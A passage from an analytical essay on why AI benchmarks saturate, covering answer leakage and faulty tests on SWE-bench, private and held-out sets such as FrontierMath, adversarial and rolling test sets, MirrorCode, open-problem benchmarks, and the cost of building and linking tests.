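GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task comes from. The release notes for that version did not exist when programmers fixed the bug.

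Leaked knowledge is therefore most useful on faulty tasks, where skill alone may not be enough to pass. It can make up for some of the points a model loses to faulty tests, so the model's score can look about right because the two errors partly offset each other.

Two months after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of that document, gives the model's score on Verified as 93.9%, or about 470 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had listed 82 tasks as faulty, which leaves 418, so the model must have solved at least 52 of the faulty ones. Some of these may have been fair after all, or the model may have been strong enough to guess what the programmers would do, or it may have remembered the answers.

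According to *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, Anthropic removed tasks on which models appeared to have memorised the answer, and the new model's gains remained however strictly it filtered them. Word-for-word recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains, but the filter could still miss vaguer knowledge, such as remembering that Django has an `edit_only` parameter.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, gives another way to check the effect of leaked answers. OpenAI ran the same leakage test on it and found fewer and milder cases. Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on Pro, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 53.4%. The gain is about 1.1 in log-odds, close to the gain of 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. If leaked answers had caused most of the improvement on Verified, the gain on Pro should have been much smaller.

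Pro's tasks also come from software projects, so this comparison cannot rule out memorisation. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the model's results, estimates that Mythos is about three months ahead of the trend on Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and raises possible memorisation as a concern. Leakage could have added roughly a month or two at most on Pro, although the model may simply be better at coding than at other things.

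Leakage does not seem to have mattered much in the early results. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, when given the right files, solved 4.9% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of later ones, a difference too small to suggest that it had learned the older fixes. GPT-4 did worse on newer tasks, but it attempted only a quarter of the benchmark. Most of the rise since then probably reflects better models and scaffolds. Even if the best model in February 2026 had solved all 82 faulty tasks from memory, it would still have solved at least 77% of the sound ones, whereas GPT-4o had solved a third of the whole set 18 months earlier.

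OpenAI concluded that improvements on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. This seems too strong, since the same new model brought similar gains on Verified and Pro. OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models it tested, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But it named specific tasks that others can check, and it reported leakage in its own model.

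A model can also find answers during a test, for example by looking up the human fix in a project's version history. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all changes made after the date of the issue the model is asked to fix and blocks internet access. It also reports that a major upgrade of its scaffold and test environment in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so part of any rise that month came from changes to the evaluation.

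### The successor's faults

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a *b* of about 3.9, nearly twice the rate on Verified. Models were better by then, and developers had spent two years improving them on tasks in the same format. Nobody has measured how much that experience carried over to Pro.

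OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents with access to each project's code examined the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find faults. The filter may also have missed faulty tasks.

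Some of Pro's faults raise scores. The tests for some tasks check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The best score is so high that models must have solved many broken tasks. The table's third column assumes that the best model solved every sound task, so the last two columns are minimums.

| Review | Broken tasks | Highest score from sound tasks | Points that must come from broken tasks | Tasks with tests that check too little | Points still unexplained |
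|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 7.7 | 4.1% | 3.6 |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 14.4 | 9.4% | 5.0 |

On either count, at least four or five points came from tasks with other faults, such as tests that demand unstated details. A model that passed one of these tasks must have inferred the hidden requirement or known the answer, unless the reviewers were wrong to call the task broken. This calculation cannot distinguish between the three explanations, but it suggests that the 80.3% overstates the share of Pro's sound tasks that models can solve.

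The reported scores seem accurate. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 with its own set-up. An independent rerun cannot detect faulty tests, though, because they give the wrong result for anyone who runs them.

Leakage can also lead developers to drop a benchmark before its scores reach the ceiling. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, an exam that combines text and images, out of its results for Claude Mythos Preview because it could not resolve concerns about contamination.

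### Whether popular benchmarks saturate sooner

If effort aimed at a benchmark shortens its life, the most popular benchmarks should be the most saturated. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on their 60 benchmarks using three measures of popularity and a rank correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. They adjusted for age because older benchmarks have had more time both to collect citations and to saturate.

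| Measure of popularity | Correlation with saturation (*ρ*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in developers' reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that cumulative exposure over time explains saturation better than popularity does, but they acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause. These results count against the simple explanation that benchmarks saturate because many people compete on them.

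They do not rule it out, partly because the sample is small. With about 50 usable benchmarks, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5. Even the correlation of 0.05 for developers' reports is compatible with one of 0.3.

The rule that a benchmark had to appear in several developers' reports also hides part of any effect of effort, because it excluded many of the 190 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found in such documents. Effort may make the biggest difference between benchmarks that developers ignore and those they work on, and the sample leaves out most of the ignored ones.

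Saturation can also make a benchmark less popular, since companies tend to stop reporting tests on which their models already do well. A heavily targeted benchmark might saturate within a year and then disappear from developers' reports, leaving it with fewer appearances than one of the same age that saturated more slowly. This would push the correlation towards zero or make it negative.

Citations are a poor measure of effort. A paper may cite a benchmark only as earlier work, and a company training a model on thousands of similar tasks may cite nothing. The scaffold that raised GPT-4's score on the SWE-bench subset from 2.7% to 28.3% would add at most a few citations. Better measures would be the number of practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, the computing time spent on them, and the number of versions a developer tries before publishing a score. Developers rarely disclose these, and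 Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

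## Private test sets

A private test set consists of questions, or their answers, that a benchmark's designers withhold from the public. This is one remedy for leaked answers, because a model cannot memorise answers it has never seen. Which routes to saturation it blocks depends on whether the designers withhold the questions or only the answers.

### What designers can withhold

Developers train their models on much of the internet. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks*, a forum post, notes that this includes published benchmarks and the solutions people post online. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a trial in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of the ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but such a clean split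 suggests that the model remembered the old solutions. Keeping the answers private removes this advantage unless people can find them elsewhere or work them out.

Hidden answers do less to stop tuning, because every score a developer receives reveals a little about the answer key. Suppose a website scores submissions to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and take the majority answer to each question. The resulting answers would score about 60% on average, without anyone reading the questions. Developers do something milder when they test several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, limits this by basing the final ranking on a hidden test set, separate from the one used to give entrants feedback during the contest.

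| What stays secret | Memorising the answers | Tuning to repeated scores | Better models, or practice on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Blocked, unless someone works out the answers | Possible | Possible |
| Questions and answers | Blocked until the questions leak | Possible | Possible |
| A second set that no company receives and that examiners score once | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |

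The last arrangement requires the examiner to run the system being tested. NIST, the agency that supplied MNIST's digits, does this when it tests commercial face recognition programs. According to Truong and colleagues, it tests all vendors in one standard environment on data they don't receive, and often keeps the data secret afterwards. Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the models on their own servers, so an examiner has to send them the questions. Examiners can therefore use a set that no company ever receives only on models they can run themselves, such as those with downloadable weights.

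### Hidden answers in early language tests

Researchers usually describe SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE as benchmarks with hidden test answers, but Truong and colleagues list GLUE among benchmarks with public content, which may refer to its questions and training examples. If the usual description is right, hiding the answers did little to delay saturation. Models passed the human baseline on SQuAD after about two years, on GLUE after 14 months and on SuperGLUE after 20. They took 39 months to reach the expert baseline on MMLU, which Truong and colleagues also class as public. MMLU's public answers probably had little to do with the longer time, since models started more than twice as far below the human baseline on MMLU as they did on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

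Hiding the test answers could not prevent the main cause of saturation, which was pretraining on general text. Models could also learn the labellers' conventions from the published examples, and the hidden answers presumably followed the same conventions. This is probably how models beat crowd workers on GLUE's task of matching Quora questions.

GLUE also reused older material. Its RTE questions came from competitions held in the 2000s, and copies with answers may have circulated long before GLUE existed.

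### Four private benchmarks out of sixty

Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones. They compared the saturation index of 56 public benchmarks with that of four private ones and found no meaningful difference. A regression that also included age, test size and other properties showed no reliable link between being private and saturation either, but it relied on the same four private benchmarks.

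In its presentation slides, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, lists private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation, and states that they have no protective effect once the general character of the questions is known. Four private benchmarks are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Even if all four had been unsaturated, that would happen by chance about one time in 15, since 31 of the 60 benchmarks were unsaturated. Comparing the index values themselves uses only a little more information. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the private benchmarks would need to average about 0.35 lower than the public ones for the difference to be statistically significant.

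If secrecy typically lengthens a benchmark's life by a few months, that would matter, but this comparison could not detect it. The effect could easily be that small. On SWE-bench Pro, leaked answers may have added the equivalent of a month or two of progress at most.

It is also unclear which benchmarks count as private. The February 2026 version of the paper has 52 public benchmarks and eight private ones, while a later version has 56 and four. Both report no meaningful difference between the two groups. Akhtar and colleagues do not name the four private benchmarks in the later version. They recorded whether a benchmark and its answers were publicly accessible, which does not separate hidden answers from hidden questions. If hidden answers were enough to make a benchmark private, SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE and FrontierMath, which are all in the sample, would account for the four. The first three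 were released before 2020.

The index may also be the wrong measure for this purpose, because leaked answers can raise or lower it. If all the top models have memorised the same answers, their scores bunch together and the index rises. If only one has, its lead lowers the index and the benchmark looks less saturated. A private test that removed this false lead would have a higher index than the public one, even though its scores would be more accurate.

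According to second-hand accounts, Florian Brand repeated the analysis in June 2026 with 118 datasets and reached the same result. That claim deserves little weight without a breakdown of the datasets, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of private benchmarks. If their share stayed the same, 118 datasets would include about eight, and their average index would still need to be about 0.25 lower for the difference to be significant.

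It is still plausible, as Akhtar and colleagues argue, that secrecy alone cannot keep models' scores from converging once developers know what kind of questions a test contains. This is a problem for Truong and colleagues' recommendation to keep a benchmark's content secret while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps the questions confidential but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outsiders need such information to judge a test they cannot see, but developers can use it to write practice tasks.

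Truong and colleagues draw a partial answer by analogy from economic theory. In one model, an employer rewards a worker on several measures but hides how much each one counts, so the worker spreads effort across all of them. Benchmark designers could likewise publish the skills they test but hide the weights. The model's result holds only under certain assumptions, such as that the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which measures suit them best. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that openness can be better when the effort it attracts leads to real improvement.

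### FrontierMath's held-out problems

FrontierMath is a private test funded by a company whose own models are evaluated on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has access to the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

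The benchmark was announced in November 2024, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did not get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI admits that it should have been more open with them. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. The comment also describes the held-out set as unseen by OpenAI, but the fuller account corrects this, since OpenAI was to receive the problem statements.

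The division later became more detailed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see in the original version of the benchmark and compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups of problems.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
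| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. It did ten points better on Tiers 1–3 but much worse on Tier 4, where it solved seven of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 held-out problems. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. On Tier 4, chance would produce a gap at least that unlikely about 7% of the time. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, showed the same pattern on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems it solved in two attempts were held out.

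These results are evidence against large-scale cheating, but they could not reveal a small advantage. The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points. Epoch AI would have to hold out about 170 problems, instead of 53, for a ten-point gap to be significant. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally difficult.

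OpenAI can also run FrontierMath itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o3-mini without Epoch AI's involvement and got different results from Epoch AI's own. It suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems. Other researchers cannot rerun the test to find out why the results differed, because they do not have the questions.

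### Questions that reach the company anyway

Running a test on a commercial model leaks the questions to the model's provider, even if no company paid for the test. Truong and colleagues point out that the provider receives the full text of every question and can store it, whereas a person remembers little of an exam. Stored questions may end up in training data, even by accident. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 ten extra times, so OpenAI's servers presumably received the 20 held-out problems at least ten times.

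A company that logs the questions from a private test doesn't get the answers with them. For most language tests this gives little protection, since crowd workers could label each question in a few minutes. FrontierMath's problems are better protected because a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A large company could still afford to have mathematicians solve 20 problems, but it would first have to find them in its users' traffic. Hiding the questions and answers therefore makes accidental contamination much less likely. The main remaining risk is deliberate cheating, which a company would have to conceal from its own staff and customers.

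Keeping problems private also does not stop models from finding shortcuts in published papers. Epoch AI lets models search the web during the test, because the problems are not public and mathematicians may look up papers too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. A preliminary analysis suggests that it skipped much of the intended work by using a 2011 preprint, which the problem's author had not known about.

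Because of these protections, fewer people can check the test. Epoch AI lets visitors read models' full answers on several of its other benchmarks, but on FrontierMath it shows them only for ten public questions. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, when the benchmark was about 19 months old. Outsiders had found many of the faults in MMLU and ImageNet by reading the questions and labels, and some of FrontierMath's errors might have been found sooner if outsiders could have done the same.

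In return, outsiders have more reason to believe a high score. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI has access to only a subset of FrontierMath, so if the corrected tier still contains held-out problems, the model failed at most one of them. Access to the solutions cannot explain such a result, which would be harder to establish with a fully public test. Tier 4 still saturated within 14 months of its release, because the models had become good enough to solve problems whose answers their developers had never been given.

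## Refreshed tests and tests of adjustable difficulty

Keeping a test secret stops models from memorising its answers, but its questions don't get harder as models improve. Some designers therefore keep changing the test. They write questions that the latest model gets wrong, replace old questions with recent ones, or choose tasks that they can make much harder once models can solve them.

### Questions written to fool a model

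In adversarial collection, people write questions for a test while a model tries to answer them. On Dynabench, a writer sees a passage and a target answer, and tries to write a question that the model will get wrong and another person will get right. The website shows the model's answer immediately. Other people check the questions the model got wrong, researchers train a stronger model on the results, and the next round uses that model.

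Natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, has one of the longest records on Dynabench. Kiela and colleagues carried over three finished rounds from ANLI, a 2020 dataset, and started a fourth.

| Round | Model that writers tried to fool | Source of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | Wikipedia |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models combined | Wikipedia |
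| 3 | Several RoBERTa models combined | Various kinds of text |
| 4 | Two models with different designs | Wikipedia's featured articles |

In rounds 2 and 3, the models that question writers tried to fool had also been trained on the questions from all earlier rounds. The best models of 2021 still scored no more than 50% on those two rounds. Random guessing would score 33%, so 50% is equivalent to solving about a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest.

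Questions chosen to fool one model may be easier for another. The ANLI questions were probably hard for that generation of models in general, since Kiela and colleagues report that results did not differ dramatically between models. GPT-3, which no question writer had tried to fool, scored barely above chance with only a few worked examples.

Retraining improved the models on the hate speech task. Trained analysts wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, and each round's model was tested on that round's entries. Overall, the models misclassified 43.9% of the entries. That share fell over the rounds, and the later models were the most accurate on every round's entries. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so it had learned more than how to classify its own writers' entries.

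Adversarial questions cost more to collect than ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues put the price of a checked example at about $0.50 for SNLI, an inference data set, and close to $1.00 for ANLI, its adversarial counterpart. At those prices, an adversarial test has to last about twice as long to be worth the money. Costs also rise with each round. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified model error. In a similar project on reading comprehension, writers needed more time per valid question as the model got stronger, and people answered the questions less accurately, which lowers the human baseline.

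Meta transferred Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, in 2022. A year later, a Contextual AI post co-written by Kiela described the platform as "still going strong" and its adversarial data sets as far from solved. By then the platform had also hosted outside contests, including BabyLM, in which teams train language models on a small amount of text. If the post is right, ANLI had gone about three years without being solved, well over twice as long as models took to reach the human baseline on GLUE. However, the post gives no ANLI scores, and its writers had reason to favor the method.

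### Recent questions and date windows

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are rolling test sets, which add recent questions and retire old ones. LiveBench draws on sources such as new mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest sites. Each problem has a publication date, so evaluators can choose to score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended.

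A lower score on newer problems does not prove that the model had memorised the older ones, since the newer ones may be harder. A second model, whose training ended before either group of problems appeared, can help separate the two causes. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Problems from 2025 | Problems from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on data up to the end of 2025 | 80% | 65% |
| Trained on data up to the end of 2024 | 60% | 55% |

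The older model cannot have seen either group, so its drop of 0.20 in log-odds measures how much harder the 2026 problems are. Adding 0.20 to the newer model's log-odds on the 2026 problems gives an expected score of about 70% on the 2025 problems. The newer model scored 80% on those, so roughly ten points of its 15-point drop came from leakage and the other five from the change in difficulty. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' log-odds equally.

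Removing leakage usually restores little headroom. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test's problems and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. It will score 73%, and replacing all the questions with new ones of the same difficulty will bring the score back to 70%. If *b*, the yearly rise in log-odds, is 2, that drop equals less than a month of progress. If the model had memorised half the answers, it would score 85%, and a refresh would undo about five months of progress.

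LiveBench's scores fit this. Although the test is refreshed regularly, the top models were only about a point apart in Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot of the leaderboard. They scored well below 100%, so the test may have had room for higher scores that no model could yet reach.

Contest problems are a convenient source of new questions because the organisers write them anyway. But the organisers aim them at human competitors, whose ability doesn't improve as fast as AI's, so a rolling test that uses them without selecting for difficulty stays about equally hard. To make room for scores to rise again, the test's designers have to select harder problems. A drop in scores then no longer shows how much leakage they removed, because the harder problems also lower scores.

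### Programs of increasing size

MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, lets designers adjust difficulty directly. The model gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, so it can see the correct output for any input. Its solution counts only if the output matches the original program's exactly on every test. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* leaderboard page, about a third of the tests are hidden from the model, which stops it from storing a table of answers.

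Designers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski describes a range from utilities of 10 to 100 lines up to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions. The 25 programs in the benchmark are much smaller than the kernel and are grouped by size into small, medium and large.

METR published a notice of *MirrorCode*'s preliminary results in April 2026 (Rein, 2026), and the full benchmark followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks at launch, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, but none completed any of the large ones.

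Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, so *b* was roughly 1.1 over that year. That is about half the rate on SWE-bench Verified and a fifth of the rate on FrontierMath Tier 4. The wide range of program sizes may explain the slower rise. But this is a single comparison over one year, and scores may have risen faster since.

*MirrorCode* costs more to run on larger programs. In the example on Epoch AI's overview page, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they count as failures under the strict rule. One attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600.

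Adamczewski planned a "really hard benchmark", but models saturated many of the early tasks before release, even though designers could raise the difficulty. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter writing on METR's behalf also says that models seem to have partly saturated the suite during development.

Epoch AI responded by leaving the ten small programs out of its leaderboard. If each program had equal weight in the launch score, Claude Opus 4.7's 56% equals 14 of 25 programs solved. If those included all ten small ones, it solved four of the other 15, or 27%. Dropping programs that every model can rebuild therefore left much more room for improvement without any new tasks. Models may soon solve the larger programs too, since Adamczewski's best guess during development was that models with more computing could rebuild programs of about 100,000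 lines.

Open-source programs also bring back the problem of leakage, because models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but does not dominate them.

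### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved mathematical problem has no published answer for a model to memorise, but a proposed solution is hard to check. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore uses only problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a polynomial with certain properties. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem with a limit of a million output tokens (pieces of text), and a mathematician confirms any solution before it counts.

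In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a problem in the collection, after two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, prompted it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve the problem at least some of the time. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) identifies it as a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

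The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) page records other revisions. Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July and dropped two whose checking programs could have missed correct solutions. In August it marked one problem as solved by humans, although the solvers said nobody could draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. In September it added a "human + AI" label and reclassified several problems. The number of problems counted as solved by AI therefore depends partly on judgements about credit.

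The highest achievable score is also unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems cannot be solved in the required form. For 50 problems, that implies a maximum score between 30 and 45.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids this difficulty. It has 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

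Lean proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI result with an 18-page written proof that took 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean, so low scores may understate its mathematical ability.

In the first test, Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems in every further attempt, ten successes in all, which suggests that its lead in the first run was not luck. Epoch AI then spent more on repeated attempts, and many other people tried the problems too.

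| Date | Who tried | Limits | Solved out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem | $300 and 72 hours each, about $20,000 in total | 2 |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | Larger budgets, over $220,000 in total | 5 |
| 29 October 2026 | Anyone, with or without AI | None | 17 |

The three extra problems that GPT-6 Astra solved cost between $363 and $1,384 per solution, all above the official limit. A score on this benchmark therefore depends partly on the budget.

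Most of the later solutions came from outside the official runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs settled many of the problems at once. Zvi's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them, so the model solved at most about 9%. Outsiders can check the Lean proofs, but not how the model found them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that claims about single-prompt solutions should count as unverified until others can replicate them.

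An open-problem test can saturate like any other because it has a fixed number of problems. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of his list. Harder problems exist, but the test gains headroom only if somebody selects and formalises them.

Optimisation tasks come closer to having no maximum score. Epoch AI points to PostTrainBench, in which AI systems improve other models by further training, and AlgoTune, in which they speed up numerical programs. Models that beat the human baseline can still score higher. In May 2026 the best PostTrainBench score was 51.1%, and Epoch AI saw no reason for progress to stop there. But every program has some fastest possible version, even if nobody knows it. If two models cut a 100-second program to 10.5 and 10.4 seconds, the test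 barely distinguishes them, although it has no official maximum.

### Comparing scores across versions

When a test changes, its new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Kiela and colleagues call this the main obstacle to adopting benchmarks that change. They point out that machine translation researchers already accept it and do not compare scores from different years of their annual contest. This is reasonable for ranking one year's entrants, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving.

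Researchers can restore the link if the two versions share some questions, or if they run the same reference models on both. For a reference model *r* and a new model *m*, the conversion in log-odds is

$$\text{logit}(p_{m,\text{old}}) \approx \text{logit}(p_{m,\text{new}}) + \left[\text{logit}(p_{r,\text{old}}) - \text{logit}(p_{r,\text{new}})\right]$$

If the reference model scores 60% on the old version and 50% on the new one, a new model's 70% on the new version corresponds to about 78% on the old. This comparison requires that the reference model saw neither version in training. If it saw the old one, its score there will be too high and the new test will look harder than it is.

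With 200 questions in each version, the estimated shift in difficulty has a standard error of about 0.2, or roughly five weeks of progress at a *b* of 2. That is tolerable for one refresh, but if designers link each version only to the one before, the errors add up, and the standard error reaches about five months after 16 refreshes. Using several reference models reduces the error less than one might expect, because the same questions tend to be hard for all of them.

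Kiela and colleagues proposed a more reliable arrangement, in which developers upload their models and the website runs all of them on every new round. They also advised scoring models on the old rounds as well as the latest one. Running older models on new rounds works if anyone can download them, but commercial developers eventually withdraw theirs, after which nobody can run them on a new version.

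Differences in test conditions can also make scores from the same benchmark hard to compare. MirrorCode's paper reports results on all 25 programs, with a limit of a billion tokens for most attempts and no time limit. The leaderboard uses 15 programs and two programming languages, with limits of ten billion tokens and seven days. The seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

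The Erdős set has an unusual version of the problem, because each published solution can enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to remove any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to November 2026, that would remove 17 problems, including the two GPT-6 Astra solved, and leave 51. Astra's score would fall from 3% to zero. The comparison would be fair, but it would no longer show the earlier model's progress.

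### Whether short lifetimes are affordable

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI accepts that many benchmarks now saturate quickly and thinks designers should build smaller ones more quickly. He says even a test that models saturate before release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. It seems to him that AI makes a large jump about every 18 months, so he suggests holding contests, perhaps every four months, on tasks that AI clearly can't do. Researchers could then compare results after the next jump with the earlier failures.

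Building time matters more when scores rise quickly. At Tier 4's rate, a test that takes six months to build has about five useful months left if designers fix its difficulty at the start. Slightly more than one team would then have to work continuously to keep an unsaturated test available. A test that takes one month to build has ten useful months left, so one team would need to spend only a tenth of its time on replacements.

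Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark supports the case for making tests quickly. Epoch AI created it in August and published results on 1 September. It could move that fast largely because 50 of the 68 Lean statements and the proof checker already existed. Small tests are less precise, however. On a 20-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so a test that size can detect a jump in ability but can't rank models that are close together.

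The opposing worry is that more money cannot make test development fast enough. The podcast's host, Anson, asks whether designers can keep spending millions of dollars on tests that may be saturated by the time they are finished. Adamczewski replies that the value of knowing what AI can do is also rising, and that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would be in great demand. He guesses that AI tools double his speed, though he is very unsure. The METR commenter partly agrees with the worry, writing that long tasks are hard to make and that this is "not just a monetary expense".

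Some of the work of building tests is hard to speed up with either money or AI. Burnham says the bottleneck for open problems is thinking of a suitable one, and that AI systems are not good at finding them. Adamczewski found them similarly weak at choosing programs for MirrorCode, although later models suggested better ones. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were more resistant to saturation, so expert curation, the most expensive part of building a test, may also keep it useful for longer. The benchmarks they compared also differed in age, which may account for some of the effect.

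Running a test also costs money after it is built. On MirrorCode's leaderboard, each model makes 90 attempts, three at each of 30 tasks. If every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, the total would be about $23,000 per model, close to the cost of one run of the Erdős set. Many earlier programming benchmarks limited spending to between $1 and $10 a task, or at most $5,000 for 500 tasks.

Tests that need human judges cost even more. In the second round of First Proof, a project that uses unpublished research problems, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions on ten problems. Two or three experts read each submission, which made between 78 and 117 reviews, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system. AI systems already earned at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Burnham suggests using judging that takes place anyway, as at the 2025 International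 Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked Google's AI solutions by the same rules as the students'. He also suggests paying academic reviewers to assess papers written by AI, though he notes that some fields already have too few reviewers.

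## Faster progress or different benchmarks

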